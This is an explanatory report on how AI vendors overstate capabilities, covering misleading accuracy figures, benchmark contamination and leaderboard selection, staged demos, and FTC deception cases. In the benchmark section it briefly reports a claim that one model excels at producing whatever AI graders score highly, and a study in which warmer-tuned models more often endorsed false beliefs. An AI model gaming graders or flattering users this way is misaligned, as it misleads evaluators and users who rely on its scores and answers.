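# Exaggerated AI Capability Claims by Vendors and Their Consequences for Oversight

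## What is capability overclaiming, and why are AI claims hard to check?

A capability overclaim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something, or can do it with a given reliability or autonomy, when the evidence at the time does not support it. Companies make such statements in advertisements, bids for government contracts and presentations to investors. Overclaims matter to oversight, the work of the regulators, public buyers, courts and outside evaluators who check and constrain AI systems. Few of these people build AI, and they learn much of what they know about a product from the company that sells it, so an inflated claim in a brochure can influence a purchasing decision or a rule. Too much skepticism also does harm, because AI has improved quickly and some claims that people dismissed as hype later proved correct.

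Lawyers and journalists more often speak of "AI washing", which means overstating how far a product or company uses AI, or what that AI can do. The phrase is modelled on "greenwashing", a word that *What Is Greenwashing?*, by the environmental group NRDC, traces to a 1986 essay by Jay Westerveld. The research firm Gartner (2017) used "AI washing" in a July press release that compared it to greenwashing and complained that vendors were "applying the AI label a little too indiscriminately". By then, more than 1,000 vendors described themselves as AI vendors or said that their products used AI. The term therefore predates 2019, though some accounts credit the AI Now Institute, a research institute at New York University, with defining it that year. In 2026 the press also began applying the phrase to employers who blame layoffs on AI, a use that has little to do with what a product can do.

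### Five kinds of overclaim

*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) lists practices that range from wholly fictitious AI to ethics pledges with no policy behind them. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sorts 283 reported failures of AI and data-driven systems and puts false claims under "communication failures", a separate category from engineering and deployment failures. For checking a claim, it is more useful to ask which part is untrue, because different parts need different evidence. The examples below are imaginary.

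| Kind of overclaim | Invented example | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is absent | A toothbrush maker sells an "AI-powered" brush that contains a two-minute timer. | The code and the parts |
| Human work presented as automation | A start-up sells an "automatic" contract reader, and sixty paralegals abroad read the contracts overnight. | Staff rosters and processing logs |
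| Overstated accuracy | A firm advertises a plant-disease app as 98% accurate after a trial in which it got 81% right. | Results on data that the seller did not choose |
| Overstated autonomy | A manufacturer calls its harvester driverless, though remote operators take over several times an hour. | A record of every human intervention |
| Features sold before they exist | A software company signs up schools for an essay-marking module that its engineers have not begun to write. | A working copy on the day of sale |

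Real cases tend to mix these. ScaleFactor, a start-up, told small businesses that its AI could replace their accountants. Raji and colleagues cite former employees who said that dozens of accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work by hand, and that some customers received books full of errors. Axios reported in *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019) that Engineer.ai raised nearly $30 million to automate app design while human developers overseas secretly made the apps.

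Andrew Ng, who runs a company that helps other firms adopt AI, told Axios that many AI systems need a lot of human help at first. This is not a fault in itself, but Ng said problems arise "when the degree of automation at a given moment is misrepresented".

### Puffery, forecasts and honest mistakes

Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the forms in which vendors describe their AI products to American local governments, and finds both puffery and checkable claims. One vendor wrote that its system could "revolutionize government operations", which nobody could test. Another reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", a claim that is either true or false.

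The label "AI" does not fit neatly into either category. The law firm Cooley reads guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, as a warning that the agency will not dismiss the label as puffery where it implies that a product performs better. The legal test for deception has its own complications, but for the definition of an overclaim, it is enough that someone could in principle check the statement.

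A forecast concerns what a system will do. Gartner predicted in the headline of its 2017 release that AI would be in almost every new software product by 2020. Readers could see that this was a prediction, so it would not have been an overclaim even if it had failed badly. A seller overclaims when it presents a prediction as a current capability. If a seller really plans to add essay marking next autumn, saying so is a forecast, but saying that the product "includes essay marking" now is false.

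Honest mistakes are harder to separate from overclaiming, because even a sincere claim needs evidence. A vendor who runs a sensible test, reports the result accurately and then sees the product do worse elsewhere has made an honest mistake. A founder who sincerely believes in 95% accuracy but has never measured it has overclaimed. Raji and colleagues describe how the gap between claim and evidence can open without anyone lying. One group manages the data, another builds the model, others explain the work to management, and salespeople pitch the product. A result can lose its qualifications at every step. Outsiders can rarely tell this from fraud, but they can establish that the evidence was missing without settling that question.

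### A claim has a date

AI changes so fast that a capability claim means little without its date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step work on their own. It found that by early 2026 agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A vendor who in 2024 advertised an agent that reliably finished half-hour programming jobs was therefore overclaiming. By the start of 2026 the same advertisement was defensible for some jobs, and it now understates what the best models can do.

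The 2024 advertisement remains an overclaim despite later progress, because the customer who paid in 2024 got the 2024 product and the seller had no evidence for the claim when making it. A claim can also be true but unsupported at the time it is made. A vendor who announces 95% accuracy without a test has overclaimed, even if a test the following month gives 96%.

Dismissals of AI capabilities go out of date too. In 2022 Raji and colleagues listed the ability of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) to generate hyper-realistic online content among the "hyped narratives", though they granted that the threat was credible. Four years later Bengio and colleagues reported that in experiments on influence and manipulation, AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people. Readers therefore need to check which year's systems a sceptical study covers, just as they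 would with a brochure. In a February 2023 blog post, *Keep your AI claims in check*, the FTC asked advertisers whether they were claiming something "beyond the current capability of any AI or automated technology", and an honest answer to that question can change within months.

### Why the buyer cannot simply check

The seller holds most of the evidence that would settle a claim, such as source code, intervention logs and test results. Developers know what data they used for training, what safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, and most outsiders know only what the companies tell them about those systems.

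Kuehnert and colleagues show that vendors disclose little even when a customer asks. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, gives vendors a fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions, including how well the product performs. Of 39 completed sheets, 21 reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance without giving a number. None of the vendors that reported an evaluation had used a publicly available dataset, so a city could not repeat the test or use it to compare two products.

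Vendors may leave blanks for reasons other than concealment. Some told the researchers that anything they wrote to a government could reach a competitor through a public records request. Others had built their product on another company's model and did not know what had gone into that model. Whatever the reason, the buyer still lacks the information.

The buyer cannot inspect the product either. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, studied early-warning systems, which colleges use to try to predict which students will drop out. Vendors' contracts generally prohibit the college from examining or changing the model, so staff see little more than a score for each student. Using the software does not reveal all of its errors. McConvey and colleagues give an illustrative case, composed from fieldwork and patterns in their data, in which an international student is struggling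 but the model scores him as likely to succeed, so he is not on any adviser's list. The adviser learns of the mistake only when the student fails to register for the next term. Advisers can notice false alarms by meeting the students concerned, but to count the missed cases, a college would have to follow up the students whom the model had scored as likely to succeed.

Performance also depends on how a system is configured and where it is used. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California used Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, to compare members of the US Congress with a database of police mugshots, and the software falsely matched 28 members. The testers had left the confidence threshold at its default. Amazon replied that police should use 95% or 99%. Raji and colleagues found that the company's own sales material had used 80% or 85%, that the advice to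 raise the threshold was in manuals that users did not read, and that at least one police client said it had not known. The same product can therefore have several error rates, and an advertised rate is no use to a buyer who does not know which configuration produced it. Changes in lighting, patients or language can also alter the error rate, even when the configuration stays the same.

An AI product can also change after the sale. Many vendors rent access to a model that runs on someone else's computers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how the provider can replace the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or its safety policies without changing the address customers use to reach it. The model may then become less accurate on the customer's task or start refusing requests it used to handle. This complicates oversight because, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out,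 the compliance file may describe a model that is no longer in use.

Small changes to a model can make it less reliable. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which developers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests barely changed. A buyer who had carefully checked the original model and then watched only the published scores would not have noticed the increase in errors.

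Finally, the word "AI" has no fixed meaning. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, made this point to IEEE Spectrum (2019), adding that many so-called AI companies were trading on the buzz around the term. In 2017, Gartner reserved the term for systems that change their behaviour without explicit programming. Two years later, Axios included the "expert systems" of the 1970s, which are large sets of hand-written rules. A benefits calculator that runs on such rules is AI by Axios's definition and ordinary software by Gartner's, and its maker can choose whichever definition suits its marketing. This makes it hard to prove that a product contains no AI, except in crude cases. It is easier to check claims about what the product does.

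### Why the boldest claim wins

Suppose two firms sell software that reads planning applications. One has measured its accuracy at 85% and reports that figure. The other claims 95% without having measured anything. A town that cannot test either product has every reason to prefer the one with the higher number, so the first firm loses the contract or starts inflating its own figure. This can push claims upward across a market without either firm being especially dishonest, as long as buyers reward higher numbers and cannot see the evidence behind them.

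The prospect of investment also encourages exaggeration. Brandon Purcell, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Axios in 2019 that AI washing tempts the head of a start-up "because you know you're going to get funding". Investors fear missing the next Google. Frank Chen of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that telling real machine learning from a marketing gloss had become detective work, even though such investors have money at stake and technical staff to help them.

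Customers may not punish exaggeration much. *AI-washing* (2025) compared reactions to companies that overstate their use of AI with reactions to companies that hide it. People judged companies that hid their use of AI more harshly on moral grounds than companies that honestly said they did not use it. Overstating had no such effect, possibly because people already expect brands to boast about AI. The study concerned consumers' attitudes, and a hospital that has paid for a failed system would presumably react more strongly.

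Vendors also have incentives not to overclaim. One told Kuehnert and colleagues that sharing more information brings better opportunities when selling to state and local government, and most of the vendors they interviewed favoured more rigorous evaluation, often as a way to stand out. A company that hopes to renew a contract also has reason not to disappoint the buyer. But a bold claim is rewarded at the sale or funding round, before any penalty, which comes only if a failure surfaces and someone traces it back to the claim. Honest competitors also bear part of that penalty, since disappointed buyers grow wary of the whole industry.

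### Who relies on the claims

Public buyers, such as armed forces, hospitals, schools and cities, are one of the three audiences that oversight depends on. They spend public money and often use what they buy on people who had no say in the purchase. In a 2017 Gartner survey, more than half of respondents named a lack of staff skills as the main obstacle to adopting AI, though the survey drew on only 83 members of Gartner's research panel. Buyers that lack staff who can build AI systems usually also lack staff who can test them.

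Members of the public decide how closely to watch an automated car or whether to act on a chatbot's medical advice, and as voters they influence how much regulation there is. The FTC suggested in its post that generations of stories about artificial beings have primed people to believe what marketers say about AI.

Regulators have to set rules for systems they did not build, and they face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Unreliable claims make this choice harder because they can lead regulators to prepare for a capability that does not exist or disregard one that does.

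## How do accuracy figures, benchmark scores and demonstrations mislead?

A seller can mislead people with a correct number. Percentages make this easy because advertisements often omit what the percentage is a share of.

### Accuracy when weapons are rare

Suppose that 10,000 people walk through a weapon detector at a stadium, and that 5 of them carry a weapon. The detector catches 90% of weapons and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average, the day goes like this:

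| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Unarmed | 499.75 | 9,495.25 | 9,995 |
| Total | 504.25 | 9,495.75 | 10,000 |

Four different measures come out of this table:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all visitors, armed or not, whom the detector classifies correctly. Here that is 4.5 plus 9,495.25 out of 10,000, or about 95%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of armed people who set off the alarm, which is 90%.
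- **The false alarm rate** is the share of unarmed people who set it off, which is 5%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alarms that are correct. Here that is 4.5 out of 504.25, or 0.9%.

If 1 in 2,000 scans involves a weapon, the manufacturer of a weapons detector can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy even though fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms is correct. A detector that never sounded would be 99.95% accurate but would find no weapons.

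The trouble is that a guard who hears "95% accurate" may assume that a person who sets off the alarm is 95% likely to be armed. That probability depends heavily on how many people in the crowd carry weapons:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × share armed) ÷ (sensitivity × share armed + false alarm rate × share unarmed)

If half of the 10,000 visitors were armed, the same detector would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be correct. A manufacturer would get this result from a trial in which half of the volunteers carried a weapon. Such a trial is useful because a test with only five weapons would reveal little about sensitivity. But the share of correct alarms in the trial doesn't predict the share at the stadium. For even half of the stadium's alarms to be correct, the manufacturer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about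 0.045%, or one unarmed visitor in 2,200, without missing more weapons.

The detector may still be worth buying, because guards would search about 500 people instead of 10,000 and find nine in ten weapons. That could be a good trade-off if an alarm leads to a quick look in a bag, but a terrible one if it leads to an arrest. To judge, a buyer needs the sensitivity, the false alarm rate and an estimate of how rare weapons are. The same arithmetic applies to hospital software that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and to the scanners Evolv sells to schools.

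### Test questions in the training data

Companies that sell general-purpose models tend to advertise benchmark scores. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and buyers care about the score mainly as a guide to how well the model will do their own work. Several things can raise the score without improving the model's performance on that work.

Language models learn from text, much of it from the web, so a published test question can end up in the training data along with its answer. The model may then recall the answer without being able to solve similar problems. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen unintentionally. Keeping test questions private offers some protection. The foundation ARC Prize does this for some tasks in ARC-AGI, its series of reasoning puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports top scores only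 on those tasks.

Training a model on questions similar to those in a test can also raise its score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models using these votes. The researchers trained several versions of a model on the same budget but varied how much of the training data came from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a separate test whose results closely track the Arena's, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mix. The benefit on other tasks was limited. Part of the gain may be real, since a model trained on what people ask chatbots may well please people who use chatbots, but an insurer that wants help with claims files would probably see little of that gain.

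Some companies get more of this practice material than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with openly published weights together received less than a third.

Outsiders can seldom prove contamination because they cannot see the training data. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra set a record in November 2026 on a test of research judgement, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz could only warn in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that the score "might involve some leakage".

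### The best score of many

Chatbot Arena also let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

A company that picks the highest of its models' scores tends to pick an inflated one, because each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes and depends partly on luck. Suppose 27 identical models enter, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 20 points above the models' true level.

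Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering the same model twice without telling the organisers. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is unsurprising because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but a company that could withdraw the lower score would have gained four places without improving its model. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

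Choosing the best of several versions is also ordinary product development. If the company releases the winner, customers benefit from whatever part of its lead is real. But the Arena did not guarantee that the winner would be released, so the version on the public leaderboard could differ from the one customers could use. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the Arena was showing a Cohere model to users less often than rival models. They disclose all this, and the statistical argument holds regardless of their interests.

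A company can also choose which benchmarks to show. Mowshowitz describes the charts OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra as somewhat selected. In most of them, OpenAI's models reached a given score far more cheaply than Anthropic's, and some included no competitors. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, at its most expensive setting, led an index compiled by an outside firm, Artificial Analysis. The top models tied when Fable ran one setting lower.

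### A setup tuned to one model

A language model needs software called a harness to play a game. The harness shows the model the game, carries out its moves and controls what it remembers. The harness can greatly change a score, as happened with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so only with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes.

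The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the problem after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly. The standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to make sense of the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much text.

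OpenAI argues that its settings are the fairer test because customers get the same ones in its products. According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standardised setup without any company's special features keeps comparisons fair. Both scores are real, but the 70.3% measures how GPT-6.2 Astra does under the same minimal conditions as every other model, while the 100% measures what it can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. A business that plans to use the model through OpenAI's own software has good reason to care about the higher figure.

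Benchmark scores are misleading when compared across different harnesses, the software around the model during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter and 62.7% on the standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the standard harness. Comparing 99.9% with 7.8% credits the new model with an improvement that partly comes from the adapter. The rise on the standard harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, was still very large.

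The choice of settings can also make a model look worse than it is. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, but with the adapter it never fell below 96.7%. A sceptic who ran the standard test only at a low setting would have badly underestimated what OpenAI's customers were getting.

### Tasks unlike the job

A model can earn a perfect benchmark score without cheating and still perform poorly at work. The games in ARC-AGI-3, for example, have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas someone who asks for help with a report may not have said clearly what they want. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

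GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have had this problem. Mowshowitz rates its intelligence very highly but found that most user feedback was negative, because the model often failed to work out what users were asking for, even though it could solve extremely hard problems. He adds that it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will mark highly. If so, benchmarks that rely on AI graders would tend to overstate its ability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded at the launch that the company had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with". Users' reactions are weaker evidence than a controlled test, but they concern the kind of work that customers pay for.

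*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, argues that leaderboards based on human votes measure how persuasive typical users find an answer rather than how well a model handles long tasks with real consequences. This is plausible for questions that voters cannot check. A person who asks about a drug interaction and gets two fluent answers may pick the more confident one. Still, the Arena, where users ask their own questions, became popular partly because multiple-choice exams were an even poorer match for what people do with chatbots.

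### Staged demonstrations

A demonstration can be more persuasive than a score because the audience sees the product work. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its new Gemini model seemed to respond to speech and live video in real time. Google later confirmed that its staff had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. By then the video had 1.6 million views on YouTube.

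Google published a blog post alongside the video explaining how it had made it. The video also carried a note, which Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* quotes, saying that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the model's answers. But a viewer who read only the note would have concluded that a spoken conversation had taken place more slowly, when there had been none.

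Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video a few days later at a Fortune magazine conference. "The video is completely real," she said, arguing that the prompts and the model's responses were real (Fortune, 2023). The responses show that Gemini could interpret images, but not that it could follow live video, which includes noticing which moment matters. A person had already done that part by choosing the frames.

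Even an unedited recording can leave out failed attempts. If a robot folds a shirt properly one time in five, a company that films ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one clean take. That take would show that the robot can fold a shirt, but not how often it succeeds, which a laundry would need to know before buying one.

### Activity and results

Sellers can also measure the wrong thing accurately. AI coding tools produce a lot of code quickly, and code is easy to count, but customers want finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares the amount of code written with the amount of software finished, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not.

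Commits, the individual changes that a programmer saves to a project, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had agents that work alongside them, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. The gains were smaller for measures closer to the finished product. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, reports that the same developers started 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. The gap is wider for lines of code. According to the study's figures in IT Brew, a trade publication, developers using agents that work alongside them produced 741% more lines and 20% more releases.

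Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, neither could replace the other at all. If economists' standard formula for such cases gives the two inputs equal weight, an assumption made here only for illustration, then raising the AI input by 180% while human effort stays the same raises output by about 24%, and no amount of additional AI could raise it by more than 26%.

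A 30% increase in releases is a large gain, and a company could honestly advertise it. The company could also truthfully advertise 741% more code, but a city that bought the tool on that basis to get its new permit system sooner would be disappointed. Releases are an imperfect measure too, because people may not use what developers release. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in the number of new apps but no increase in total use.

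## When does an exaggerated AI claim break consumer protection law?

American law treats claims about AI products much as it treats claims about other products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Act does not define deception, so the FTC (1983) set out a test in a letter to Congress, and it now applies that test to AI.

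### The test for deception

A company deceives its customers if it makes a statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable customer on a material point. The FTC does not have to show that the advertisement fooled anyone. The company's motive does not matter either, a principle Sayyed (2026) calls well settled in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*.

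The reasonable customer is an ordinary member of the group the advertisement addresses. The FTC would judge a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know, and an advertisement offering a cure to dying people by how it would affect an ordinary person in that position. An AI company that sells to radiologists can therefore assume more medical knowledge than one that sells to parents, although a radiologist may know no more than a parent about how the company tested its model.

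Sellers are not liable for every misunderstanding. The FTC's letter quotes a 1963 decision that says a seller may use the name "Danish pastry" even if a few people think all such pastry comes from Denmark. But if reasonable customers could read a statement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false reading. An accuracy figure can therefore be true and still deceptive, for example if ordinary buyers of the stadium weapon detector took "95% accurate" to mean that 95% of its alarms were correct. The FTC might need a survey to prove that buyers read it that way, because it asks for outside evidence when an advertisement does not make its implied meaning clear. A correct explanation in small print may not protect the seller, since many reasonable people read only the headline.

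The FTC generally doesn't act against puffery, but a vague phrase can be unlawful when it makes other exaggerated claims more believable. In a 1978 case, a company that had called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" argued that nobody would take the phrase literally. The FTC disagreed, because the advertisement also made grossly exaggerated claims about the antenna, and the phrase gave customers more reason to believe them. By the same reasoning, "revolutionary AI" might be acceptable on its own but count against a company that prints it beside an invented accuracy figure.

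A point is material if it is likely to affect a customer's choice. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims are material, because the company probably wouldn't advertise something it thought customers did not care about. The FTC usually presumes the same of information about safety, cost and how well a product works. A company that advertises an accuracy figure would therefore struggle to argue that the figure was immaterial.

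### Evidence before the advertisement

Advertisers also need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it, a requirement known as substantiation. In a policy statement attached to a 1984 decision, the FTC explained that anyone who states a fact about a product implies that they have grounds for it, and that customers would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew there were none. An untested claim can therefore break the law even if it is sincere or happens to be true.

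The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider reasonable. Claims about software that warns nurses of sepsis would need much stronger evidence than claims about software that sorts holiday photographs. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have at least the tests that the advertisement describes.

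Evidence gathered after a company makes a claim does not cure the violation, but it can affect the FTC's response. The agency may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case, assessing the evidence the company already had, and deciding how broad an order to impose. If later tests show that the claim was true, the FTC says that suing is often inappropriate. AI products complicate this because they change so often. A later test of the version customers bought could help the company, but a test of next year's model would show little about whether the original claim was true.

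The FTC usually asks for this evidence privately, one company at a time. It used to send public demands to whole industries, but concluded that these were costly and added little or nothing to enforcement. A city choosing between two AI products therefore can't expect to learn from the FTC what evidence either vendor has, unless a case becomes public.

### One claim from start to finish

Workado, an Arizona company that formerly traded as Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text. From September 2023 to August 2024, it charged $49 a month for unlimited use. Workado claimed on its website that the tool was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

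According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway, not Workado, had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% figure came from their test on academic writing. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday text, and the company had run no tests of its own on that kind of writing.

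The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. In their best result on a mix of human and AI writing, the model classified 74.5% of texts correctly, but it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC's April 2025 press release announcing the case mistakenly gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content. The 53.2% figure is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts that it caught. If both results came from the same test and half of its texts were written by people, the detector must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly. Chris Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", but a coin toss would have mislabeled half of the human texts as AI-written, compared with about 4% for the detector on these assumptions.

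The lower figure still mattered most to many of Workado's customers. Marketers used the tool to find passages in AI-written copy that other detectors might flag, so they could rewrite them. A detector that missed almost half of AI-written texts was nearly useless for that purpose. Workado also presented its false alarms as a strength, saying the tool was so good that "it will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

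Applying the deception test to this claim is straightforward:

1. Workado made an express statement. "98.3% accuracy" is a number that somebody could check, so the company could not call it puffery.
2. The statement was likely to mislead the people it addressed. A marketer who read that the detector had learned from blog posts would reasonably expect the figure to apply to blog posts.
3. The claim was material, both because it was express and because accuracy is the main thing a customer wants from a detector.
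4. Workado lacked a reasonable basis. It had a real test result, but for a kind of writing that its customers rarely submitted.

The FTC charged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado had no evidence to support it at the time. Either would have been enough to break the law. The second is often easier to prove when a company has run no tests, because the FTC does not need to measure the product's accuracy.

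The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on these facts. The FTC's *Decision and Order* records that Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's commissioners approved the final order by three votes to none in August 2025. It bars the company from making claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The terms published for comment in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) also required Workado to email its customers about the settlement and to post a description of its evidence beside any new claim within a day. That last term would give buyers information they seldom get. The order was to last 20 years and required no payment. Workado would face a civil penalty, of up to $53,088 per violation, only if it broke the order.

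### Missing tests and missing products

Two more cases concerned a lack of testing. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC (2025) alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's legal documents and advice matched a human lawyer's, and had not hired any lawyers to check them. The final order, from January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and write to people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may compare its service to a real lawyer again if it obtains sufficient evidence. This allows for improvements in the technology, as today's models are far better at legal work than those of 2021.

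IntelliVision claimed that its face-recognition software for home security systems had "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for either claim, or for its assurance that a photograph could not fool the software. IntelliVision also said that it had trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. Customers could not have discovered this by using the product. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that independent test results for the software from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, undermined the company's claims. The FTC's final order requires IntelliVision to have competent and reliable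 testing before it makes such claims again.

In the other cases, the companies sold automation that did not work as advertised or did not exist. Air AI marketed "conversational AI" that could supposedly replace sales and customer service staff. It sold a package of software and business coaching for $15,000 to $30,000, and licences to resell the software for up to $100,000. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) describes "glitchy software" and an analytics tool, Sherlock, that never appeared. It also alleges that Air AI promised refunds but rarely paid them, and that customers lost roughly $19 million.

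Air AI settled with the FTC in March 2026, according to MLex's *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices* (2026). The FTC obtained a proposed judgment of $18 million, but suspended most of it because the company and its owners could not pay. They were to pay $50,000, about a quarter of a cent for each dollar that the FTC says they took. The settlement was therefore worth very little to customers who had borrowed money to buy the package, but the proposed order also banned the company and its owners from selling business opportunities.

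Growth Cave sold people the chance to run online courses. It claimed that its software, GrowthBox, would "automate nearly 100% of the process", but the FTC alleged that users had to upload their advertisements by hand, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The FTC obtained an order against the operations manager, Jordan Marksberry, with a $48.6 million judgment and a ban on selling business opportunities. The FTC's other allegations included false promises about earnings, as in the Air AI case, so the judgment is a poor guide to what an exaggerated claim about software would cost on its own.

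Cox Media Group's "Active Listening" is a simpler case of a product sold without the AI it advertised. Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, told small businesses that an AI system could pick up conversations through phones, televisions and smart speakers, then send advertisements to people nearby who seemed ready to buy. They also claimed that people had agreed to be listened to. According to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026), the system had no such capability. The firms bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a markup, and the lists often had little to do with the areas that customers had paid for.

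The FTC (2026) announced settlements totalling $930,000 in May and made the orders final in August. MyChesCo's *FTC Finalizes $930,000 Settlement Over ‘Active Listening’ Claims* reports that Cox paid $880,000 and the other two firms paid $25,000 each, with the money going to Cox's customers. The case is odd because the product would have been more alarming if it had worked. Many people already suspect that their phones listen to them to choose advertisements, and Advertising Law Updates' *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements* (2026) attributes this partly to two decades of technology companies boasting about how much they know.

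### Helping others to deceive

A company can also break the law through claims that other people make. The FTC and the courts call this "means and instrumentalities" liability. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which it may apply: a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material that they then use on customers, provides an inherently deceptive product, or provides a product knowing, or having reason to know, that the recipient will use it to break the law.

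The first of these matters most for AI claims because many companies resell software they did not build. Suppose a developer that has never tested its software gives resellers a brochure advertising 99% accuracy. The developer could be liable for the brochure even if it has no contact with customers. The reseller could be liable too, since it needs its own reasonable basis for what it advertises. If the developer publishes honest results and the reseller misuses them, as the FTC says Workado did with the students' figures, the reseller is at fault.

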